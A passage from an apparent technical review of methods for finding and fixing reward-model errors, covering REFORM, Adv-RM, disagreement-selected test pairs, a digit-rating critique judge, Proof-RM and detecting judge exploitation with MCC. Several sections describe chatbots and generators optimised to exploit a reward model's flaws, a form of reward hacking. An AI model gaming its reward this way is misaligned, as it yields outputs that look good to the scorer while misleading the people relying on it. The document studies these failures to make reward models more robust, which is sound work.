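The search found errors that other methods missed. Random changes to the text and prompts asking a language model to vary a named attribute, such as clarity, found overrated bad responses but did poorly at finding underrated good ones. The failures also depended on the model. Pathmanathan and Huang found failures related to how a preference model based on Qwen 2.5 14B handles several languages, but didn't find them with Mistral 7B.

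### Adding the failures to the training data

Pathmanathan and Huang generated new responses only for the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss. The model ranks these pairs most confidently, so they seem unlikely to reveal errors, but earlier work had suggested that such pairs have a large influence on training. They kept the responses that met one of the two inequalities, paired each with the original response from the opposite class, and trained a new preference model from scratch on the old and new pairs.

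The table gives the results for Mistral 7B on two datasets about helpfulness and safety.

| Dataset | Pairs before | Pairs after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH | 42,537 | 46,790 | 63.28% | 62.69% |
| PKU BeaverTails | 73,907 | 81,297 | 68.75% | 67.01% |

Both datasets grew by 10%, although the paper describes the addition as 5%. If each selected pair yielded one good and one bad failure example, the increase would be 10%, but the search didn't always succeed with bad responses. The counts may therefore include responses that the filter later removed.

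Each test set had 512 pairs, so the accuracies differ by only three pairs on Anthropic HH and nine on BeaverTails, and either difference could be due to chance.

Pathmanathan and Huang measured robustness by having a language model alter responses in the test pairs, either by padding them or by capitalising, repeating or misspelling harmful words, and checking how far accuracy fell. On average it fell less after REFORM on both datasets, except with capitalisation. They put the average improvement at 35% to 45% across models. If that is a relative reduction, a 40% fall in accuracy would shrink to about 24%.

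These alterations closely resemble the failures that the search finds, which are full of padding, stray capitals and misspellings. The result is therefore good evidence that the added pairs repair errors of that kind, but it provides little evidence about well-written responses with one false step. Pathmanathan and Huang do not claim robustness to changes in general.

The model had to be retrained from scratch. Training the existing BeaverTails model further on the new pairs alone lowered its accuracy from 68.75% to 51.51%, about what random scores would get. Adding a penalty on changes to the model's internal representations raised this only to 52.32%. Every new pair contradicts the original model's scores, so training on nothing else may have taught it to reverse its rankings in general.

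### Adv-RM

In REFORM, a response's label depends on which chatbot wrote it. Bukharin and colleagues take the label from a second preference model instead. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a generator by reinforcement learning to write responses that the target model $R_1$ scores highly and another model $R_2$ scores very low. The generator's reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y) > T(x) \\ R_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

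Here $T(x)$ is the average score that $R_1$ gives to an ordinary chatbot's responses to the prompt, and $C$ is large enough that the second line always gives a lower reward. Both models' scores are first rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The method allows for a larger ensemble of preference models, but the experiments used two.

The weight $\lambda$, which was between 8 and 12, prevents the generator from searching for responses that one model rates as excellent and the other rates as good. In this example, $T(x)$ is 0 and $\lambda$ is 10.

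| Response | $R_1$ | $R_2$ | Reward with equal weights | Reward with $\lambda = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models approve | 4 | 1 | 3 | −6 |
| Only the target approves | 1 | −2 | 3 | 21 |

Equal weights can't separate the two responses, but $\lambda = 10$ strongly favours the disputed one. In an experiment that used a larger preference model in place of human judgement, 93% of the generator's responses passed a strict test, which required the target to score them above average and the larger model to put them in roughly the bottom 5%. With equal weights the success rate fell to 16%, and without the threshold $T(x)$ it was zero.

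Training a chatbot only to maximize its score from $R_1$ rarely exposed failures, with a success rate of 1% to 3% on the same test. The chatbot often wrote good responses with small quirks, such as too much formatting.

A filter then keeps only responses that $R_1$ scores above $T(x)$ and on which the two models disagree far more than they do on ordinary text. Each one becomes the rejected response in a pair. The chosen response comes from the ordinary chatbot and scores above average but below the rejected response, so the target model misranks every pair.

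Human judges confirmed that the found response was worse in 100% of the pairs for the Skywork model, 83% for the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron and 79% for the largest one. Some of the remaining pairs may be ties, but adding all the pairs unchecked would still put many doubtful labels into the data.

Disagreement between the two models is a useful sign of low quality only for unusual responses. It correlated at −0.70 with the larger model's score for the generator's responses, but at only −0.05 for ordinary chatbot responses.

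### What the added pairs changed

Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 pairs to the original data, trained a new preference model from scratch, searched for its failures and repeated the process. After two rounds, the generator could no longer find successful attacks. Adding more pairs made the final chatbots worse, perhaps because the responses found this way are too similar to one another.

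Overall accuracy on RewardBench rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%. Chat Hard improved from 61.2% to 64.0% and reasoning from 89.4% to 90.7%, while Chat fell from 97.2% to 96.1% and safety barely changed. The benefit was larger in RLHF, where chatbots kept improving for two to three times as many steps before their quality declined. This may be because RLHF pushes chatbots toward high-scoring responses, including strange ones that a fixed benchmark doesn't contain. Training with two rounds of the search took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF.

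### Test pairs chosen by disagreement

Disagreement between preference models can also select pairs for a test, much as Cooper and colleagues used disagreement between judges to find difficult critiques. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, took 1,000 prompts with five responses each and had ten preference models score them all. They rescaled each model's scores to run from 0 to 1. For models $A$ and $B$, they then picked the pairs with the largest

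$$D = \left|\left[A(x,y_1) - A(x,y_2)\right] - \left[B(x,y_1) - B(x,y_2)\right]\right|$$

If $A$ prefers $y_1$ by 0.6 and $B$ prefers $y_2$ by 0.3, $D$ is 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9. Selecting ten pairs for each of the 45 combinations of models reduced the 10,000 available pairs to 450. Claude Sonnet 4 judged which response in each pair was better, and on a sample of 200 pairs it agreed with the majority of three researchers 94.5% of the time.

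The resulting ranking differs sharply from RewardBench 2's. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which had the best average there in mid-2025, came last of the ten, agreeing with Claude on 24.9% of its pairs. The older Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B came first, with 91.6%. The order changed little over five runs with different prompts and chatbots, whereas tests built from randomly chosen pairs gave much less stable rankings.

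The 24.9% means that when Skywork-Reward-V2 and one of the other nine models put a pair in opposite orders, the judge agreed with Skywork-Reward-V2 about a quarter of the time. It does not mean that the model misranks three quarters of ordinary pairs. Exactly one model in each such disagreement matches the judge, so the average rate across all the models has to be close to 50%. The ten published rates average 49.9%.

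Some of the disagreements are also matters of taste. For example, two responses to a question about what happens if a lemming jumps off a cliff both correctly explain that mass suicide by lemmings is a myth. Claude preferred the more comprehensive response, while a Skywork model preferred the shorter one.

Luo and colleagues also used 4,500 such pairs for training. This raised the overall RewardBench 2 score of a preference model based on ArmoRM from 56.8% to 59.9%. Its mathematics score rose from 51.6% to 56.1%, but its score for staying on topic fell from 64.2% to 58.8%. Luo and colleagues report no comparison with 4,500 randomly chosen pairs, so the overall gain may come from the extra labels and not from how they selected the pairs. Further training on these pairs did not cause the damage it caused in REFORM, possibly because the model already ranked many of them correctly.

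### Applying the searches to counterexamples: an analysis

Nobody appears to have run any of these searches on counterexamples, so we can only infer how well they would work. The main difficulty is keeping the label correct, because changing a single digit can turn a spurious counterexample into a working one. A harmful response, by contrast, usually remains harmful when a search misspells a few words or adds some padding.

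Suppose a developer asks a chatbot for spurious counterexamples to the claim that $n^2 + n + 41$ is always prime, and the chatbot picks values of $n$ from 0 to 99 at random. Fourteen of those values give a composite number, so about 140 of 1,000 responses will accidentally contain a working counterexample. REFORM's filter keeps the supposedly bad responses that outscore the chosen one. A response with a working counterexample is as good as the chosen one, so it should outscore it and pass the filter about half the time.

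| | Preference model overrates 10% of spurious cases | Preference model overrates 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Working counterexamples kept | 70 | 70 |
| Spurious counterexamples kept | 86 | 17 |
| Share of kept pairs with a wrong label | 45% | 80% |

Labels become less accurate as the preference model improves, because a good model overrates few spurious counterexamples, so those that work by accident make up a larger share of what the search finds. Guiding the text with scores could add to the problem. When a search for overrated spurious counterexamples reaches the digits of $n$, it picks tokens that raise the score, and a model with some ability to recognise working counterexamples would steer it from 39 to 40. In a search for underrated good responses, the same ability would steer it from 40 to 39.

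The case in each response found therefore needs a new check. For the prime formula, a program can do this immediately. A developer with such a program doesn't need chatbots that reliably write good or bad responses. They can generate many responses, use the program to label each one good or bad, score them with the preference model and keep the pairs it misranks.

The search can also keep the claim, the number and the arithmetic the same and change only the surrounding words. The label would then mostly stay correct, though the new wording could still introduce a false explanation. This search would find failures caused by tone or length but miss those caused by bad arithmetic.

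Without a mechanical checker, experts have to check the responses that are found, which means paying for labels again. Using a language model instead is risky, because when people rejected a counterexample to a definition, Opus accepted it 47% of the time.

Disagreement also can't reveal an error that all the preference models share, as Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose two models each misrank 40% of a set of counterexample pairs. If their errors are independent, the second model correctly ranks 60% of the pairs the first misranks, so comparing the two exposes most of the first model's errors. But if both misrank the same 35 of every 100 pairs, the comparison exposes only 5 of the first model's 40 errors.

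The two models seem likely to share errors here. Both may fail to detect whether 1601 is prime, and both may reward the same confident layout. Many preference models also have related training data, and five of the ten that Luo and colleagues tested belong to the Skywork series. Adv-RM's filter makes this worse for counterexamples because it keeps only responses on which the models disagree unusually strongly. A fluent response with $n = 39$ looks ordinary, so it would probably not pass.

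A search also returns each kind of error in proportion to how often the model makes it. If a preference model favours any response that presents a counterexample, its misranked pairs will mostly be ones where a correct defence should win, and adding only those to the training data could teach it to favour defences instead. To avoid this, the developer can match each of these pairs with one where a working counterexample should beat a defence, even if the model already ranks that pair correctly.

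## What training on labelled critiques and proofs does to ranking accuracy

Retraining a preference model on pairs it misranks is worthwhile only if it then ranks other pairs better. A study of counterexample pairs should report ranking accuracy on four kinds of material:

- new pairs like those in training, such as other claims about primes
- pairs on new subjects, such as topology or the meaning of *neighbour*
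- ordinary preference pairs, such as two summaries of an article
- responses from a chatbot that developers have optimised against the scores

Training can improve a model's accuracy on one set of test pairs and reduce it on another. Further training in REFORM lowered accuracy on the original test pairs to about chance, whereas the added pairs in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* barely changed RewardBench scores.

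Nobody has measured all four for counterexamples. The closest evidence comes from two 2026 studies, one on conceptual critiques and one on mathematical proofs. Each study trained models to assess one text at a time.

### A judge that answers with one digit

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* uses expert ratings from LMCA. On that benchmark, a judge normally writes out its reasoning several times and its ratings are averaged, which takes a lot of compute. Training on written reasoning would also require good examples of it, but the LMCA experts mostly supplied numbers.

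The researchers instead asked Qwen 3.6-27B for a single digit from 0 to 9, with no reasoning. A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Taking only the ten digits and rescaling their probabilities $p_k$ to add up to 1 gives an average rating:

$$\hat r = \sum_{k=0}^{9} k\,p_k$$

This average can separate critiques that a single digit would leave tied. If the model puts 60% probability on 7 and 40% on 8 for one critique, and 60% on 7 and 40% on 6 for another, the most likely digit is 7 for both, but the averages are 7.4 and 6.6. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, found that ratings sampled from judges are often tied, and that they are unstable and bunch near the top of the scale.

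Like a preference model, the resulting judge takes one response and returns one number in a single pass. But it is trained on ratings instead of pairs, so it can also use positions that have only one critique.

Before training, Qwen ranked almost as accurately without written reasoning as with it. Its weighted pairwise ranking error was 0.108 when it answered with a single digit and 0.100 with reasoning, averaged over three attempts.

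### A target spread around the expert's rating

The researchers trained Qwen with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to them. For a weight matrix $W$, the correction is the product of two thin matrices, $BA$, and the corrected matrix is $W + BA$. With a rank of 16, correcting a 5,000 by 5,000 matrix takes 160,000 new numbers instead of 25 million.

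Training only the average rating to match the expert's would allow bad solutions. A model could match a rating in the middle of the scale by splitting its probability between 0 and 9. The researchers therefore gave the model a target for all ten digits, shaped like a bell curve around the expert's rating $y$:

$$t_k = \frac{e^{-(k-y)^2/2s^2}}{\sum_{j=0}^{9} e^{-(j-y)^2/2s^2}}, \qquad L = -\sum_{k=0}^{9} t_k \log p_k$$

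The width $s$ sets how far the target spreads. Suppose an expert rates a critique 0.5, which is 4.5 on a scale from 0 to 9, and $s$ is 1. The target then puts 35% of its probability on each of 4 and 5, 13% on each of 3 and 6, and very little elsewhere. Each of the three predictions below has a mean of exactly 4.5.

| Model's prediction | Loss |
|---|---|
| 46% on 0, 46% on 9, 1% on each other digit | 4.61 |
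| 10% on every digit | 2.30 |
| 35% on 4 and on 5, 12% on 3 and on 6, 1% on each other digit | 1.46 |

The loss is lowest, at 1.42, when the prediction equals the target. Unlike the Bradley–Terry loss, it doesn't keep falling as the gap between scores widens. It also penalises small errors only slightly, which suits ratings that another expert might have placed a little higher or lower.

### Lower error on all five splits

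The researchers split the critiques into training and test sets in five different ways and trained Qwen on each training set for three epochs (passes through the data). Error on the test critiques fell on all five splits. Training closed about half the gap between the original Qwen and Claude Opus 4.8, which wrote out its reasoning three times per critique. The trained model often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude Opus 5 has since overtaken Opus 4.8.

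Three epochs turned out to be too few. On one of the five splits, the fourth, the researchers trained another model for twelve.

| Split 4, test error | Before training | 3 epochs | 12 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| English critiques | 0.1106 | 0.0758 | 0.0532 |
| Mandarin translations | 0.0980 | 0.0835 | 0.0547 |

The longer run more than halved the error on English critiques, even with only 262 training critiques instead of 343. It had fewer because the researchers set aside a quarter of the training positions for validation. A measure of how well the model's ratings fitted the training data rose from 0.20 after three epochs to 0.98 after twelve. The error still fell, although such a close fit often means that a model has memorised its training data and will do worse on anything else. The researchers didn't do a longer run on the other four splits, so the size of this extra gain is uncertain.

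Preference training usually uses far more than a few hundred ratings. Qwen probably already had much of the necessary ability and mainly learned how to express it as a rating. The researchers interpret the result the same way.

### Fewer high scores for bad critiques

Most of the improvement was on critiques the expert considered very weak. On one test split, after training, Qwen no longer gave a high score to any of the 100 critiques the expert had rated 0.1 or lower.

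| Very weak critiques | Number | Average score before training | Scored 0.9 or more before | Scored 0.9 or more after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by models | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| Written by people | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

Qwen was too lenient with nearly everything. Fluent prose may explain the difference between the two rows, but not why even the weak human critiques averaged 0.62. Cooper and colleagues put the average expert rating in LMCA at a little over 0.3 and found that few models had a lower squared error than a constant guess at that average. Learning the right scale would therefore make a judge look much more accurate on some measures, but it wouldn't lower the ranking error, which depends only on the order of the scores. To lower that error, Qwen must have reduced its scores for weak critiques more than for good ones.

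The selectors deliberately included critiques that earlier judges had overrated, which may exaggerate both Qwen's original error and its improvement after training. For example, if a judge overrates 50 of 1,000 bad critiques, and the selectors keep all 50 but only 100 of the other 950, the judge overrates a third of the resulting collection instead of 5%. The effect on Qwen would be weaker, because the selectors used other judges and Qwen shares only some of their errors. Still, a random sample of weak critiques would probably contain fewer that Qwen overrates, so training would have fewer errors to correct.

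### Rewrites and translations

When the researchers reworded the test critiques, the trained Qwen model kept its advantage over the original model and gave the reworded critiques nearly the same ratings as before. This suggests that it had not merely learned to mark down the typical wording of model-written critiques, since rewording should then have removed the benefit.

Translation into Mandarin gave less consistent results. On two of the five splits, the model trained for three epochs ranked the translated critiques less accurately than the original Qwen did. On the fourth split, the longer training nearly closed the gap between the languages, so the weaker results may be partly due to stopping too early.

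These tests make it unlikely that the model had just memorised phrases. But rewriting a critique roughly preserves its length and keeps the same kind of objection. If language models tend to raise the same few stock objections, a judge could learn to mark those down without following the argument, and rewriting would not change its scores. The researchers acknowledge that such superficial cues may remain.

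Besides giving stable ratings, a judge of counterexamples needs to notice when the argument changes. In the Aunt Dahlia example, it should give a reworded critique the same score, but change its score sharply if an edit makes the critique blame the wrong premise. Testing the trained judge on such edits would show more directly whether it follows the argument.

### Making flawed proofs

In *Proof-RM*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to read a mathematical problem and a proof and decide whether the proof is correct. They call it a reward model, but it is a judge that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Each training example contains a question, a proof and a label of "true" or "false".

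True-or-false verdicts on theorems would have been easier to label than proofs, but they are also easier to guess. One of the researchers, who had some math olympiad experience, tried 20 statements from DeepTheorem, a dataset in which a model must prove or disprove each statement. He spent up to five minutes looking for a counterexample to each one and called it true if he found none. He got 70% right without writing any proofs.

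The problems in *Proof-RM* come mainly from mathematics competitions. The researchers took correct proofs from official solutions and a mix of correct and incorrect ones from students' exercises. Language models then produced more proofs by rephrasing existing ones, solving the problems themselves, or filling in key steps that the researchers had removed from correct proofs.

The flawed proofs that look most like correct ones come from having a model fill in missing steps, since the surrounding text is unchanged. In one example, two players take turns writing S or O in an empty square in a row of 2,000, and whoever first completes SOS wins. The task is to prove that the second player can always win. The key idea is a trap, two S's with two empty squares between them. Anyone who writes in either empty square loses, because the opponent can finish SOS with an S if they wrote an O, or with an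 O if they wrote an S. The official proof has to show how the second player creates a trap. The model wrote only that she "can eventually create a trap", without explaining why the first player couldn't prevent it.

The counts below show how closely a proof's label depends on where the proof came from. They are sums of figures in the published breakdown of the training data.

| Origin of the proof | Correct | Flawed | Share correct |
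|---|---|---|---|
| Official solutions | 3,688 | 0 | 100% |
| Rephrased by a model | 6,394 | 825 | 89% |
| Students' work, including reworded and translated copies | 385 | 266 | 59% |
| Written by a model from the problem | 2,777 | 2,770 | 50% |
| Missing steps filled in by a model | 657 | 1,653 | 28% |
| Deliberately empty or very short answers | 0 | 1,489 | 0% |

A model could recognise a rephrased proof by its style, call it correct without checking any steps, and be right 89% of the time. This corresponds to log-odds of 2.05 that the proof is correct.

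### Labels from five checks

DeepSeek-R1 checked each proof three times, and GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash checked it once each. Yang and colleagues kept a proof only if all five verdicts agreed. They then had people check samples from every combination of problem source, method and the model that wrote the proof. They discarded a whole combination if people's agreement with the models' verdicts fell below a threshold, which rose from 75% in the first batch to 90% in the last.

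This second filter was necessary because 12 of the 30 combinations that people checked failed. For instance, when GPT-5-mini rephrased solutions from the USA Mathematical Olympiad, the five checks unanimously rejected 13 of the sampled proofs, but people agreed with only about four of those rejections. Agreement among language models is therefore weak evidence when they tend to make the same mistakes.

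The process left 20,904 triplets and took less than 100 hours of human work. Yang and colleagues estimate that labelling each proof by hand would have taken at least 1,200 hours. Individual labels may still be wrong, because the final threshold allows one disagreement in ten.

### Rewarding the verdict

Yang and colleagues trained versions of Qwen3 with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. They used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model when its verdict matched the label. They had also tried training it to imitate the written checks, but its reasoning got worse, probably because it picked up stylistic habits instead. *JudgeLRM* (2025) reports a related result across five categories of questions, with imitation improving judges less where more of the questions required reasoning.

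The digit judge improved a great deal through supervised training, which seems to conflict with this. It may have improved because it imitated ratings rather than written reasoning, or because most of its gain came from very weak critiques, which may need less reasoning to reject.

Rewarding only the verdict caused a different problem. A model sometimes rambled and repeated itself but still reached the right verdict, and the reward reinforced the rambling until training collapsed. Yang and colleagues added another language model to detect repetition and hasty conclusions, and gave no reward to the 0.6% to 2% of checks it flagged.

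The length of the checks could also bias the verdicts. Explaining why a proof fails takes more words than approving it, so "false" verdicts tend to be longer. Suppose a 500-token check ends in "true" and a 1,500-token check ends in "false". If all tokens count equally, the longer check has 75% of the influence on training, which may push the model towards "false". If all checks count equally, each has 50%, but each token in the shorter check then counts for more, which Yang and colleagues think pushes the model towards "true". They combined the two methods, giving 60% of the weight to equal checks and 40% to equal tokens, so the longer check in this example would have 60% of the influence.

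Neither correction tests whether the objections in a check are valid. The trained model rightly rejected the flawed proof about the SOS game and identified the actual flaw, that the first player might prevent the trap. But it also objected to a sound step. The proof uses the fact that an odd number of squares is empty on the second player's turn to show that some empty square has either two empty neighbours or none. The model called the odd number irrelevant, but it matters because if every empty square had exactly one empty neighbour, the empty squares would form pairs and their number would be even.

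### Accuracy on new proofs

Training improved accuracy at every size and on all three test sets. Two of the sets, the Open Proof Corpus (OPC) and ProofBench, come from other researchers. The number to the left of each arrow is the accuracy before training.

| Model size | Own test set | OPC | ProofBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 71.6% → 76.8% | 70.8% → 75.7% | 59.3% → 67.5% |
| 14 billion | 71.9% → 79.0% | 69.4% → 77.4% | 59.8% → 68.5% |
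| 32 billion | 72.5% → 82.4% | 70.2% → 81.3% | 56.9% → 69.4% |

On the researchers' own test set, the largest model did better than GPT-5-mini (74.6%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (74.5%), two of the models that had labelled its training data. But this set has only 238 proofs, so the smallest model's gain is about 12 proofs. The proofs also come from the same sources and methods as the training data, so a model could score higher by recognising where a proof came from. The gains on OPC and ProofBench are better evidence that the model learned to check proofs.

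These are shares of correct verdicts, not ranking accuracies. A breakdown of errors allows a rough conversion. Yang and colleagues sorted 97 flawed proofs by type of error and found that training raised the detection rate for all three types:

- unjustified assumptions, from 53.3% to 61.7%
- gaps in the logic, from 42.7% to 56.8%
- invented results, from 41.3% to 55.6%

Averaged over the 97, detection rose from about 44% to 57%. The test set also contains 97 flawed proofs. If these are the same 97 and the detection figures are for the smallest model, that model's overall accuracy implies that it accepted about 90% of the correct proofs both before and after training.

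If every correct proof were paired with every flawed one, the trained model would accept only the correct proof in 52% of pairs, up from 40% before training. It would accept only the flawed proof in 4%, down from 5%, and give both proofs the same verdict in the remaining 44%. Training mostly turned ties into correct rankings, since reversals were already rare.

Yang and colleagues also tested something closer to ranking. They collected 48 model-written proofs for each of 18 recent competition problems, had the judge check each proof eight times, and used the share of "true" verdicts as the proof's score. They measured how often the highest-scoring proof among $k$ candidates was correct. If 12 of the 48 proofs for a problem are correct, a random choice succeeds 25% of the time. A perfect judge choosing among four random candidates succeeds whenever at least one is correct, which happens 70%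 of the time. The 8-billion-parameter model chose better than its untrained version and matched or beat some much stronger commercial models.

Training helped less when the test proofs were written in a different style. Gemini 3 Pro rewrote them in the style of online forums, textbooks and research articles. Training improved the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy by only 1.5 points on the forum versions, 3.3 on the textbook versions and 2.5 on the article versions, compared with 5.2 on the original proofs. The forum gain would be about four proofs in a set of 238, though Yang and colleagues consider the results clear generalisation. The rewriting may also have made some of the labels wrong, because forum posts leave out steps and a proof with a missing step may no longer count as correct.

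Varied errors in the training data seem to matter more than varied problems. A model trained only on rephrased proofs scored 69.9%, down from 71.6% before training. Another, trained on a similar amount of data but only on proofs generated by DeepSeek-R1, scored 74.1%, so a smaller dataset can't fully explain the first model's drop. Since 89% of the rephrased proofs are correct, the first model may have learned to approve proofs too readily.

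### Which outcomes the two studies measured

Both studies measured the effect on material like their training data, but neither tested ordinary preference pairs.

| Outcome | Conceptual critiques | Mathematical proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Similar material | Yes, error fell on all five splits | Yes, accuracy rose by 5 to 10 points |
| New subjects | No, only rewrites and another language | Partly, new collections of proofs in the same subject |
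| Ordinary preference pairs | No | No |
| After optimisation against the scores | No | Only by choosing among existing proofs |

LMCA's training and test sets both contain critiques from the same broad mixture of subjects. The researchers could easily have tested on new subjects instead, for example by training on ethics and politics and testing on decision theory. The dataset isn't public, but Epoch AI notes that researchers can request access, so others could run this test.

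The missing results on ordinary pairs matter much more if developers use the trained model to score everyday chat as well as critiques or proofs. A model that has learned to look for refutations could undervalue a helpful chat answer that refutes nothing.

### Accuracy after optimisation

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* leaves optimisation against the judge to future work and predicts that exploitation will be a major challenge. Choosing the best of 48 proofs, as in *Proof-RM*, is a mild form of optimisation, because the models that wrote the proofs were not trained against the judge. A chatbot trained against a judge for thousands of steps can find flaws in the judge that no existing proof would reveal.

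One way to detect this is to keep comparing the judge's verdicts with the truth while the chatbot trains. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) does so for reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a judge supplies the reward. The judge stays fixed, the chatbot changes, and a separate answer checker shows which answers are correct. The study counts a decline in the judge's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) during training as a sign of exploitation:

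$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of right answers the judge accepts, $FN$ is the number of right answers it rejects, $TN$ is the number of wrong answers it rejects, and $FP$ is the number of wrong answers it accepts. An MCC of 1 means every verdict is correct, and an MCC of 0 means the verdicts are unrelated to whether the answers are right.

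Plain accuracy can hide the problem. Suppose the chatbot writes 100 answers before training and 100 after it.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 40 of 50 | 78 of 80 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 10 of 50 | 18 of 20 |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| MCC | 0.60 | 0.15 |

The chatbot has improved, and the judge's accuracy hasn't changed. But the judge now accepts 90% of the wrong answers, so its approval hardly distinguishes them from right ones, and further training would do little to remove them.

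For counterexample pairs, a developer could save the chatbot at intervals during training, sample several responses to each claim, and measure how often the preference model scores a working counterexample above a spurious one. Without a mechanical checker, experts would have to rate the new responses. A judge that sees other rated critiques of the same position might do some of the rating, since Cooper and colleagues report fairly accurate ratings with that method. This judge would have to be different from the one supplying the reward, because otherwise a critique that exploits the judge's errors would score high in both training and evaluation.
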